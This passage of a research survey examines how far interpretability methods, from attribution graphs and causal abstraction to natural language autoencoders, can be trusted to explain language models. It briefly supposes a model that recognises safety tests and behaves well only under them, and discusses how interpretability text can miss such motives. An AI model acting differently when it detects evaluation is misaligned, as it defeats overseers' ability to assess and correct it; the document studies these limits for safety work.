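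5. They ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

This is good evidence that the model represents the state and uses it to find the capital. The prompt still said "Dallas" and never mentioned California, so if the model had only memorised an ending, there would be no reason to expect California's capital. Lindsey and colleagues also chose their labels before they measured the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results.

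But the two-step explanation is incomplete. The graph also contains arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the longer route. The interventions were also strong. To suppress a feature, the researchers set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which the network might never do by itself. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

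### The graph describes a stand-in

There is a more basic weakness. Like most attribution graphs, this one describes a more readable stand-in for the model, called a replacement model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how they built it. They trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to take over the work of Claude's MLPs, the small networks inside each layer. Training minimises the following sum over all the layers:

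(difference between the stand-in's output and the MLP's output)² + penalty for active features

The stand-in therefore scores well if it produces nearly the right numbers using few features, whether or not it reaches them in the same way as the original. A printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a person doing long multiplication, but it is a poor guide to how the person does it.

The imitation isn't perfect either. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model on words that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The replacement model's top prediction matched the original's in half of the cases.

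To study a single prompt using a transcoder-based stand-in for the network, researchers add a correction at each layer for the transcoder's errors and copy the original network's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between tokens. The corrected stand-in then gives exactly the same output as the original. The corrections guarantee this match, so it doesn't show whether the two work in the same way.

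To find out, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes inside both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences then grew significantly from layer to layer. A test of individual features was more encouraging, with a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of removing the first feature from the original model.

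Copying the attention patterns also leaves a gap in the explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph connected its answer, "B", to features on the correct option. But it didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, which most people would want explained.

The stand-in can also merge steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a version with a separate transcoder for each layer gave a path through seven features, all related to Copenhagen. The cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but it hides a process in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen each other in turn. If the original model uses that process, the cross-layer graph is less faithful to it than the per-layer graph.

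Lindsey and colleagues accept that their graphs are only hypotheses about Claude, which have to be tested by intervening on Claude itself. Some of these interventions provide only weak evidence, because the technique holds earlier layers at fixed values, which guarantees certain effects. The researchers therefore rely most on changes in the model's output, such as the change from Austin to Sacramento.

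### Scores for faithfulness

One successful swap doesn't show how much of a behaviour an explanation covers, so researchers also use scores. The simplest scores come from removing parts of the network, usually by replacing their activations with zeros, averages, or values from another input. A part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it disrupts the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour remains when everything else is removed.

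Makelov and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, finishes a sentence in which Mary and John go shopping and John then hands milk to somebody. The missing last word should be "Mary". They subtracted the model's score for the wrong name from its score for the right one. The average difference was about 3.5, which made the right name about 33 times as likely as the wrong one.

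Suppose a researcher claims that a certain circuit is responsible for this preference. Removing every component under study reduces the difference to 0.5, and restoring only the circuit raises it to 2.9. The share of performance that the circuit recovers is

(circuit − everything removed) / (whole network − everything removed) = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8

Next, the researcher removes only the circuit, and the difference falls to 0.8. The share of performance lost is

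(whole network − circuit removed) / (whole network − everything removed) = (3.5 − 0.8) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.9

So the circuit is sufficient for 80% of the preference and necessary for 90% of it. But a circuit can score close to 100% and still leave out some of what the network does, because some parts of a network oppose the right answer. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, found a feature that discouraged Claude from saying "Austin" when that was the likely next word. A circuit that omits such parts can recover *more* than 100% of the preference.

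The scores also depend on seemingly minor choices, such as what a researcher substitutes for the parts they remove. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) describes earlier research in which small changes of this kind had large effects, so a score reflected the researcher's decisions as well as the circuit. The paper also varies seven defensible choices of this sort and concludes that circuit-level evidence doesn't hold up when they change.

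Necessity and sufficiency can also disagree completely. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) has an example small enough to check by hand. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. With A switched off, B still produces the right output, and with B switched off, A does. Neither is necessary, and each is sufficient. Three different circuits therefore match the network's normal output perfectly, but they don't make the same predictions about damage:

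| Proposed circuit | Matches the normal output? | Output when X = 1 and A is off | Output when X = 1 and B is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| B alone | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| *The actual network* | | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both A and B is entirely correct. Someone who chose the smallest circuit that fits would have to pick A or B alone, and either choice would be wrong.

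*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that which parts a test finds depends on how they work together. Damaging one part has no effect if another can do the same job, but restoring it to a damaged network reveals what it does. If the network needs both parts, damaging either one reveals it, but restoring only one has no effect.

### Swapping one step of an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a more ambitious standard because it tests a whole algorithm. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if researchers can match its steps to parts of the network so that changing a step always has the same effect as changing the matching part. They test this with interchange interventions, which set a step and its matching part to the values they would have had on a different input.

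In one standard task, the network receives four inputs, a left pair and a right pair, and must determine whether the inputs match within both pairs or within neither. One hypothesis is that the network first checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and then checks whether the right pair gives the same result.

- **Original input:** 5, 5, 2, 7. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is no.
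- **Second input:** 3, 8, 1, 1. The left pair doesn't match.
- **Swap:** keep the original input, but replace the stored result for the left pair with the one from the second input. Now the algorithm treats neither pair as matching, so its answer changes to yes.

The researchers then take the part of the network that supposedly stores the result, copy its state from the second input into the run on the original, and see whether the network's answer also changes to yes. They repeat this with many pairs of inputs and calculate

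interchange intervention accuracy = swaps where the network and algorithm agree / all swaps

If they agree on 93 swaps out of 100, the accuracy is 0.93. The Dallas experiment took a similar approach. Its algorithm goes from city to state to capital, and Lindsey and colleagues replaced the state.

This test is strict because the network has to give the answer that the algorithm would give after an odd internal change. It seems natural to conclude that an algorithm with perfect accuracy is the one the network uses.

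### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that conclusion on networks small enough that they could go through the possible explanations one by one. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

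They first looked for circuits by removing parts of the network in every possible combination, and found 85 that still computed XOR without error. Then they looked for logical steps that fitted the activations of the neurons in each circuit, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

One neuron can have several interpretations, with nothing in its activations alone to favour one over another. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only the second is 1, 2 when only the first is 1, and 3 when both are. If activations of 1 or more count as "yes", the neuron computes whether at least one input is 1. If only 3 counts, it computes whether both are. If 2 and 3 count, it copies the first input.

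Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for places where the network might carry it out. They tried only two algorithms by hand and found 159 ways to match them to the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks made the problem worse. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to four tasks. None of the networks had exactly one circuit interpretation.

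It is sometimes harmless for a network to have several explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that adding a variable that never affects the output produces a different but equally faithful circuit. Other circuits in the XOR network may each show only part of a network with backups, like A and B in the example with two copies. But the two XOR algorithms are different accounts of how the network reaches its answer, and both passed a test that already involved interventions.

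There is now some direct evidence that alternative explanations occur in real language models as well as in networks with six hidden neurons. Large models learn thousands of tasks, which might have ruled out most of the alternatives. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) took groups of neurons that seemed to explain how language models from three families answered ordinary questions, and tested every subset of each group. Alternative explanations were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

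*Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that researchers can also get substantially different circuits for the same concept if they replace their examples with others that mean the same thing. This could partly reflect noise in the search methods, but an engineer who gets two different circuits still doesn't know which to believe.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

To use causal abstraction, researchers have to decide how an algorithm's steps may correspond to a network's activations. The simplest option is to match each step to particular neurons. Researchers often allow a linear map instead, which lets a step correspond to a direction across many neurons. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some concepts seem to be stored nonlinearly.

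Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction on the map, the test is almost empty. Under their assumptions, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. The main assumptions are that:

- different inputs always produce different activations;
- each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output;
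- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.

The first assumption means that each activation uniquely identifies the input that produced it. A complicated enough map can therefore recover the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then agrees with the algorithm because the map has computed the algorithm's answer.

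Sutter and colleagues then showed that this can happen in practice. They used a task like the one with Mary and John, and language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. Their algorithm checks the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible neural network as the map, the algorithm reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models that had received no training. It also fitted the two smallest models after training. Those models never learned to do the task, so the algorithm is clearly not a faithful explanation of how they work.

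However, these maps had low accuracy on names that hadn't appeared in their training, even though they worked on new sentences with familiar names. This suggests that researchers should require an explanation to work on inputs that differ substantially from those they used to find it. This requirement wouldn't guarantee the right explanation, but it would catch maps that have mostly memorised their examples.

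Restricting the map to linear functions also helps. In the largest model, the accuracy of a linear map rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as it should for a faithful explanation. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but can't justify it formally, and their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself did on the task. A high score therefore supports an explanation only to the extent that there is independent reason to think the network stores information the way the map assumes.

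### Interventions that create a new route

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues identified another way for a successful intervention to mislead. It affects methods that search for a single direction in a network's activations and patch only that direction. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It has three hidden units:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

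The first unit contains the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input through to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and a researcher wants the network to act as if the input were 5. For an input of 5, the units would be (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit works, as it should. But the researcher could instead patch the direction that combines the first two units equally. The first unit differs by 4 between the two inputs and the second doesn't differ, so the patch spreads the change evenly and adds 2 to each:

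(1, 0, 1) → (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The network now outputs 5 because the difference in the ignored unit has activated a unit that is normally silent. Makelov and colleagues call this a dormant pathway. Patching either unit alone would have changed nothing. The output is the same as it would be if the researcher had found where the network stores the input.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. Earlier research had shown that information about the order of the names passes between certain attention heads, and that an MLP layer between those heads contributes little. Patching that whole layer slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. Yet by searching within the layer, the researchers found a single direction that reduced the preference by 46.7% when patched. After they removed the component of the direction that couldn't affect the output, the reduction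 was only 13.5%. For comparison, they found another direction in the main stream of activations that passes from layer to layer. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour the wrong name on average. After a similar removal, the reduction was still 127.5%.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the search method, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argued that even intuitive, desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition, and that the illusions in real models came from how the experiments trained and tested the directions. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argued that an explanation can still help predict and control a model even if it activates a dormant pathway.

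The first argument has some force against the tiny-network result. Makelov and colleagues admit in a footnote that if someone describes the network's hidden layer using different axes, the "illusory" direction becomes the faithful one. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss, because redescribing that model the same way would mean mixing separate components. As for usefulness, a researcher who only wants to change the model's answer may not care which route the change takes. But someone who wants to know how the model normally works should care, because the intervention has added a route the model wasn't using.

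The Dallas result could in principle involve the same problem, but the swap isn't the only evidence for it. The Texas features were already active on the Dallas prompt, and suppressing groups of features had the effects that the graph predicted. Testing the pieces separately is useful because a dormant pathway tends to show up as a combination that has an effect even though its pieces have none on their own.

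### Whether one fitting explanation is enough

Researchers might not mind that several explanations pass. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, associated with the philosophers Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, that an explanation is good if it serves its purpose. If two circuits both let an engineer predict and control a model's answers, the engineer can use either. Physicists similarly use whichever of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics is more convenient, since the two start from different quantities but make identical predictions.

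Another response is to rank the explanations that pass and keep the best, perhaps by a virtue like simplicity. But Méloux and colleagues found that ranking by simplicity couldn't narrow the candidates to one, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than an entirely different one. Finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable in general, and in the network with two copies of its input, the smallest circuits were the wrong ones.

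Williams and colleagues think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand. This view, called explanatory pluralism, rejects the assumption that a network has one true set of parts waiting to be discovered. Biologists similarly explain an animal in terms of organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. They can treat a neuron's firing as a simple event when studying a brain circuit and as a complicated process when studying the cell.

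Pluralism is convincing when explanations answer different questions. "The model goes from city to state to capital" and a detailed account of the neurons involved can both be true. But pluralism doesn't resolve the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues compared explanations of the same behaviour, at the same level, under the same rules. If a neuron computes whether both inputs are 1 according to one explanation, but only copies the first input according to another, a pluralist still has to say whether the two explanations conflict.

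A practical test is whether the explanations predict different results for any possible change to the network or its input. If they don't, they may be two descriptions of the same mechanism, and understanding either is probably enough. If they do, researchers should make the change and see which prediction is right. For example, switching off A and B separates the three circuits that matched the network's normal output. Until then, someone who holds one of the explanations understands the network only for questions on which all the remaining explanations agree.

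Suppose a model behaves well in safety tests, and two explanations of its behaviour fit every transcript. One is that it recognises the tests by their fake-sounding company names, and the other is that it recognises them by the lack of typing errors in the messages. An engineer who has heard only the first explanation puts in realistic names, sees that the model still behaves well, and decides that it is safe to release. If the second explanation is right, the model still recognised that it was being tested.

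## Explanations of a network written by another model

Most interpretability tools produce output that a person must put into words. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) writes the explanation itself, so an engineer who wants to know how a model recognised a safety test can look for a sentence about it. The built-in test of an explanation uses reconstruction rather than intervention. A second model tries to rebuild the original activation from the text, and according to Anthropic's announcement, the explanation is good if the reconstruction is accurate. How much a reader can learn from an NLA depends largely on whether accurate reconstruction is the right standard.

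### From an activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with three copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations, usually from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. The other two become the verbalizer, which describes the activations in text, and the reconstructor, which tries to recover the activations from that text.

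The researchers give the verbalizer a fixed prompt that asks for a description and insert the target's activation where the numbers for one token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a few short paragraphs, about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor has only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It receives the text but not the activation, and a simple learned formula converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

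If h is the original activation and ĥ is the guess, training reduces the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. To show how good the guesses are, the researchers compare them with always guessing the average activation, h̄. They call the result the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

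The fraction of variance explained (FVE) is 1 for perfect guesses and 0 for always guessing the average. If the average squared error is 0.15, and guessing the average would give 0.5, the FVE is 0.7.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, since the original activation is always available as the target. The verbalizer has no known correct descriptions to learn from, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

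This procedure doesn't require the text to be readable English. In some early runs the text became garbled while the FVE kept rising, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 passages that broke off at random points and asked it to list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" there. Then they trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The verbalizer therefore first learned to describe activations from the guesses of a model that had seen only the passages.

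To keep the text readable after that, they subtract a penalty from the verbalizer's reward. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

Σ p × log(p / q)

Here p is the probability that the verbalizer now gives to a possible next token, and q is the probability it gave after the warm start. The penalty is zero if these probabilities have not changed. The penalty keeps the style close to Claude's summaries, so the text stays fluent whether or not it is true.

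The choice of summaries greatly affects how plausible an NLA's claims are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) describes an experiment in which Michael Zhang and Alex Turner warm-started an NLA with implausible summaries. This NLA finished with an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for a standard NLA, but a language model acting as judge found only 0.7% of its claims plausible, against 7.6% for the standard one.

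### Training on questions with known answers

Activation oracles take an activation and a question, such as whether the model is aware of being evaluated, and answer in English. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles* describes a model trained to hint at a secret word without stating it, as in the game Taboo. Researchers used an oracle to get the word from the model's activations.

Researchers train oracles on questions whose answers they know. For example, if a user has asked for a paradox about quantum mechanics, researchers can take an activation from later in the conversation, ask the oracle what the assistant will discuss, and mark the answer. Unlike an NLA's training, this directly rewards true answers. But it can only cover questions that researchers can mark, so an engineer looking for hidden motives relies on the oracle's skill generalizing to questions they can't.

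Activation oracles have so far generalized unevenly. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that their answers are often too vague to be falsifiable, and that they confidently make up details when pressed. Many of their apparent successes came from inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modest but significant improvements from better training data.

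Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer unprompted text as evidence. An oracle's yes to "Does the model think the user is Russian?" may be based only on the question, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without a question to suggest it. This is an advantage, but an NLA may never mention what an engineer needs to know.

### The evidence from Claude

The NLAs for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. The text also became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. For example, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 on one classification test rose from 83% to 86%. The case studies are more persuasive, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check what the text suggested.

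One of these was the couplet about the carrot, where the explanation of Claude's activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted the original result from the edited one, and added a scaled-up version of the difference to Claude's activation at the end of that line. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Some of the new lines were odd, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing Claude's activation outright with the edited reconstruction is a more precise test, and it had no effect on Opus 4.6.

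Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the intervention may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Claude for a random odd number, but its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it nearly always gave an even one. They changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA text and steered Claude with the difference. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. This is good evidence that the state affected the choice. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

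In the Russian case, the NLA text referred to Russian before the user had mentioned vodka, the most obvious cue. Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, references to that language appeared in the NLA text well before Claude used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

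NLA text also contains confabulations, fluent statements that nothing in the network or its input supports. The text for the couplet quoted "Wearing my white jacket", a phrase that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another Claude model extract claims about the input and check them. Claims about general themes were right more often than names and quotations. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA text named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Even the false claims were usually close to the topic.

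True claims were also more likely to recur in the text for neighbouring tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore read NLA text for its themes and give more weight to claims that recur. This is sensible, but neighbouring activations contain similar information and the same verbalizer produces all the text, so repetition is much weaker evidence than independent confirmation.

Removing true claims from the text damaged the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the results were noisy. The confabulation rate stayed roughly flat as the FVE rose during training, even though the removal results suggest that training for better reconstruction might reduce it.

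### Picking out a state without describing it

Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld think that this result points to a problem with the standard itself. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, they argue roughly as follows:

1. An NLA's text scores well if the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from it.
2. For that, the text has to pick out the right activation.
3. Text can pick out an activation without saying what it does in the network, or while getting this wrong.
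4. A statement about what the activation does earns credit only for bringing the reconstruction closer, and not for being true.
5. A high score therefore doesn't show that the text is right about what the activation does.

The third premise is familiar from ordinary conversation. The description "the man in the red hat who is waiting for his wife" can help someone find the right man even if he is unmarried.

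In their main example, the text describes a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. They call the first part identifying and the second part characterising. If the reconstructor can find the activation from the first part alone, deleting the second part makes no difference to the score. Replacing the second part with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would also matter little, as long as the new words led to roughly the same activation. An intervention could distinguish between these accounts. If the model is deciding to soften bad news, suppressing the state should make its reply blunter.

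Reconstruction therefore can't guarantee a true account, but the score may still be some evidence of one. If an activation contains a plan to soften bad news, mentioning the plan should often help to reconstruct the activation, and a false account should often do worse. Only experiments can settle how closely accuracy and reconstruction are correlated.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could reply that characterising words matter, since changing "reward" to "penalty" changed both the reconstruction and Claude's answers. Šekrst and Geld answer that the new word made the reconstructor produce a different activation, and that steering Claude, not the score, showed what the activation did. They add that the result doesn't show whether the state was a belief about rewards or, for example, a representation of the instructions.

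Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, which could be taken as evidence that the score favours truth. But all of those claims were about the input, so the result isn't direct evidence about characterising claims. Removing false claims that were close to the topic also did more damage than removing unrelated ones, as one would expect if the score measured closeness and true claims were usually the closest.

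The best reply is that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues never treated the score as proof, checked each case study by another method, and recommend that others do the same. Šekrst and Geld accept this but object that such checks are hardest to find where they matter most. In the Russian case, the training data contained evidence. But if the text suggests that a model believes it is being tested, researchers can show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, yet that state might only be a response to artificial-looking prompts. This is a serious difficulty, but researchers can still intervene on a released model and see whether it behaves as the text would lead them to expect.

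### How much the text distinguishes

Several experiments support the distinction between identifying an activation and characterising it. In *Cycle Consistent Activation Oracles*, Chalnev (2026) independently developed a similar method for Qwen3-8B, an open model. Chalnev generated text for 1,000 activations, rebuilt each activation from its text, and looked for the closest original. This was the correct one 95.7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Chalnev comments that this mostly confirms that the round trip from activation to text and back works, not that the descriptions are good. For example, when the input was about Alice giving apples to Bob, the text described Sarah giving away marbles.

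The text also omitted information that was in the activation. For multiplication problems with two-digit answers, it never included the exact answer, although a probe on the same activations identified the first digit every time. Even a correct answer wouldn't have shown that the target had worked it out, because a verbalizer that can tell the input was "4 × 7 =" can calculate "28" itself.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested text from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B by changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative and checking whether the reconstruction got worse. Reconstruction from the original text scored 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the 1,517 claims made a noticeable difference when changed. Paraphrasing the text left the score high, while hiding its content words made it collapse, so the score seems to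 depend on the gist. The 2% is a lower bound because the method isn't very sensitive. In a control test, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

Dingeto also trained small NLAs on artificial stories whose contents were known exactly. In all five standard runs, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes, where the reconstruction relied on a false word. For example, the verbalizer might write "mirror" whenever the story contains a lamp, and the reconstructor learns that "mirror" means a lamp. With a separately trained reconstructor, the share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23.

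Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in Claude's NLAs by paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points and translating it into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that the NLAs don't rely much on codes in the wording or order. But if an explanation falsely mentions a "mirror", the French translation is just as false and could carry the same code. Denamganaï tried another model's reconstructor on two released NLAs and found signs of private conventions in the one for Gemma-3-12B but not in the one for Qwen2.5-7B.

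Denamganaï also proved that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Suppose someone swaps "cat" and "dog" in everything the verbalizer writes, and swaps them back before the text reaches the reconstructor. Every reconstruction stays the same, but a person reading the text would mistake cats for dogs and vice versa. The proof doesn't show how often trained NLAs do anything like this, so Denamganaï measured what a reader can learn from the text.

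A language model wrote short, true accounts of 96 conversations. It then wrote up to eight rivals to each account, changing one or two claims. A second model, the judge, read the NLA text for the conversation and had to pick the true account. Its score was the share of rivals that the true account beat. Because the wording could give some answers away, the judge also tried each line-up with NLA text from the wrong conversation, which gave a floor:

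gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor) = (0.615 − 0.563) / (1 − 0.563) ≈ 0.12

With the NLA text, the judge got only 12% of the way from the floor to a perfect score for Qwen2.5-7B and 26% for Gemma-3-12B. With the conversation itself, the judge got 99.7% of the way. When the rival accounts described other conversations, the judge scored 0.857 with the Qwen text. The text was therefore good evidence of which conversation the activation came from, but poor evidence for picking the true account from similar accounts of that conversation.

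Anyone could check those accounts by reading the conversations, so Denamganaï also tested a claim about the model's processing. Qwen and Gemma answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion. Sometimes the hint changed the answer, and sometimes it pointed to the answer the model gave anyway. The prompts looked alike in both cases, so only the run without the hint showed whether the hint had made a difference.

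The activations contained some of this information. On one set of questions, a probe separated the two kinds of case with a score of 0.73 for Qwen and 0.87 for Gemma, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But none of the 465 NLA texts for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma mentioned a hint, and judges who read them got no more than 8% of the way from the floor to a perfect score. An activation oracle for Gemma did no better, although Denamganaï gave it only a general request to describe the text. The experiment covers only two fairly small models and one position in each prompt, but it tests the kind of claim that worries Šekrst and Geld, and the NLAs left out the cause. An engineer therefore shouldn't treat a motive's absence from an NLA text as evidence that the model lacks that motive.

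### Confabulation and better reconstruction

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) counted confabulations in text from the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model split the text into separate claims, compared them with the input, and found 76% to 93% of them unsupported or contradicted. Yet a judge that was given only the NLA text picked the real continuation of a passage out of ten options at least 96% of the time.

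An example from an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B shows how text can be both unreliable and informative. The input was about the singer Jonn Hart, whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA text gave three different real names, all wrong, but it would still help a reader guess that the passage was about somebody's real name.

Lek and colleagues then trained new NLAs for three open models and found that confabulation got worse as reconstruction improved. FVE correlated at 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90 with an index of faults in the text. The index combines unsupported claims with writing faults, so the correlations don't measure confabulation alone, but both kinds of fault increased. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of confabulation stayed flat. They studied different models and counted claims differently, so both results may be right, and neither gives reason to expect that more training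 of this kind will solve the problem.

Part of the problem may be that the standard reward does not reflect some true information. If an activation is equally likely to point left, right, up or down, for example, the description "it is horizontal" is useful because it rules out two of the four directions. But the average of left and right is zero, so a reconstructor that has to make a single guess does no better on average with the text than without it, and the verbalizer gets no reward for writing it.

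Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and trains the reconstructor to remove the noise with the help of the text. If the noisy activation looks as though it points either right or up, "horizontal" now settles the matter. The text from Flow-NLA was about as informative as the text from the standard method, and it contained fewer unsupported claims:

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Flow-NLA |
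|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most of the claims were still unsupported by the input, but an unsupported claim can be true of the network. An English message gave little support for "The user's first language is Russian," so a judge would probably count that claim as a confabulation, even though Claude seems to have inferred it. The percentages therefore aren't simply error rates for claims about what a model is thinking, but they do show that readers can't tell from the NLA text which details to believe.

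### Three conditions for accepting an explanation

Šekrst and Geld propose three conditions for using NLA text as evidence. The first is independence, which means that a test the verbalizer's training couldn't have adapted to must be able to show that the explanation is wrong. They suggest editing a characterising claim in the explanation and running both versions through the reconstructor. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim. If it changes, researchers can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

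Dingeto offers another kind of check: train the target model so that probes can easily read certain information from its activations. In a small language model, a probe then ranked true claims in the verbalizer's text above false ones 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. This works only for information chosen in advance, which probably excludes the unexpected findings that make NLAs attractive.

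The second condition, reference, is that an explanation must be about the state it describes, not merely caused by it. The activation affects what the verbalizer writes, but so do the fixed prompt, Claude's summaries and the penalty on changes of style. Šekrst and Geld therefore propose that NLAs report identifying claims separately from characterising ones, so that readers can see which the reconstruction score supports. This would help, though the two kinds of claim aren't always easy to tell apart. "The user is Russian" could be a mistaken description of the conversation or a correct description of what the model inferred.

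The third is stakes, since an explanation needs better evidence the more harm it could do if it is wrong. A published error rate may be enough for someone who only wants ideas about where to look next, but a characterising claim should pass an intervention test before it goes into a safety audit. Šekrst and Geld would also treat the error rate for claims about the input as the minimum for claims that nobody can check. This is a reasonable precaution, but it is an assumption, and they admit that nothing guarantees that verbalizers confabulate equally often about both.

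### What a reader of NLA text has

A reader of NLA text has a good deal of evidence about its reliability, unlike Norman, the clairvoyant, who had no evidence for or against his power. That evidence differs between kinds of claim. NLAs have a good record on the general topic of the input, so a reader can reasonably believe that an activation came from a passage about Korean history, though they would usually know this already from the passage. The open models' record on names, numbers and quotations is so poor that a reader should assume a detail is wrong until they have checked it.

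NLAs have almost no track record on claims about what the model is doing with the information. Such claims could turn out to be mostly true, but a reader who knows how often the same text gets details wrong has reason to doubt them, so even Goldman's theory wouldn't let that reader simply rely on the process being reliable. When an NLA's text suggests that a model has recognised a test, the reader has only a hypothesis. Such hypotheses may be valuable. People investigating a strange reply in Russian, for example, might never have thought to ask what the model had assumed about the user's first language.

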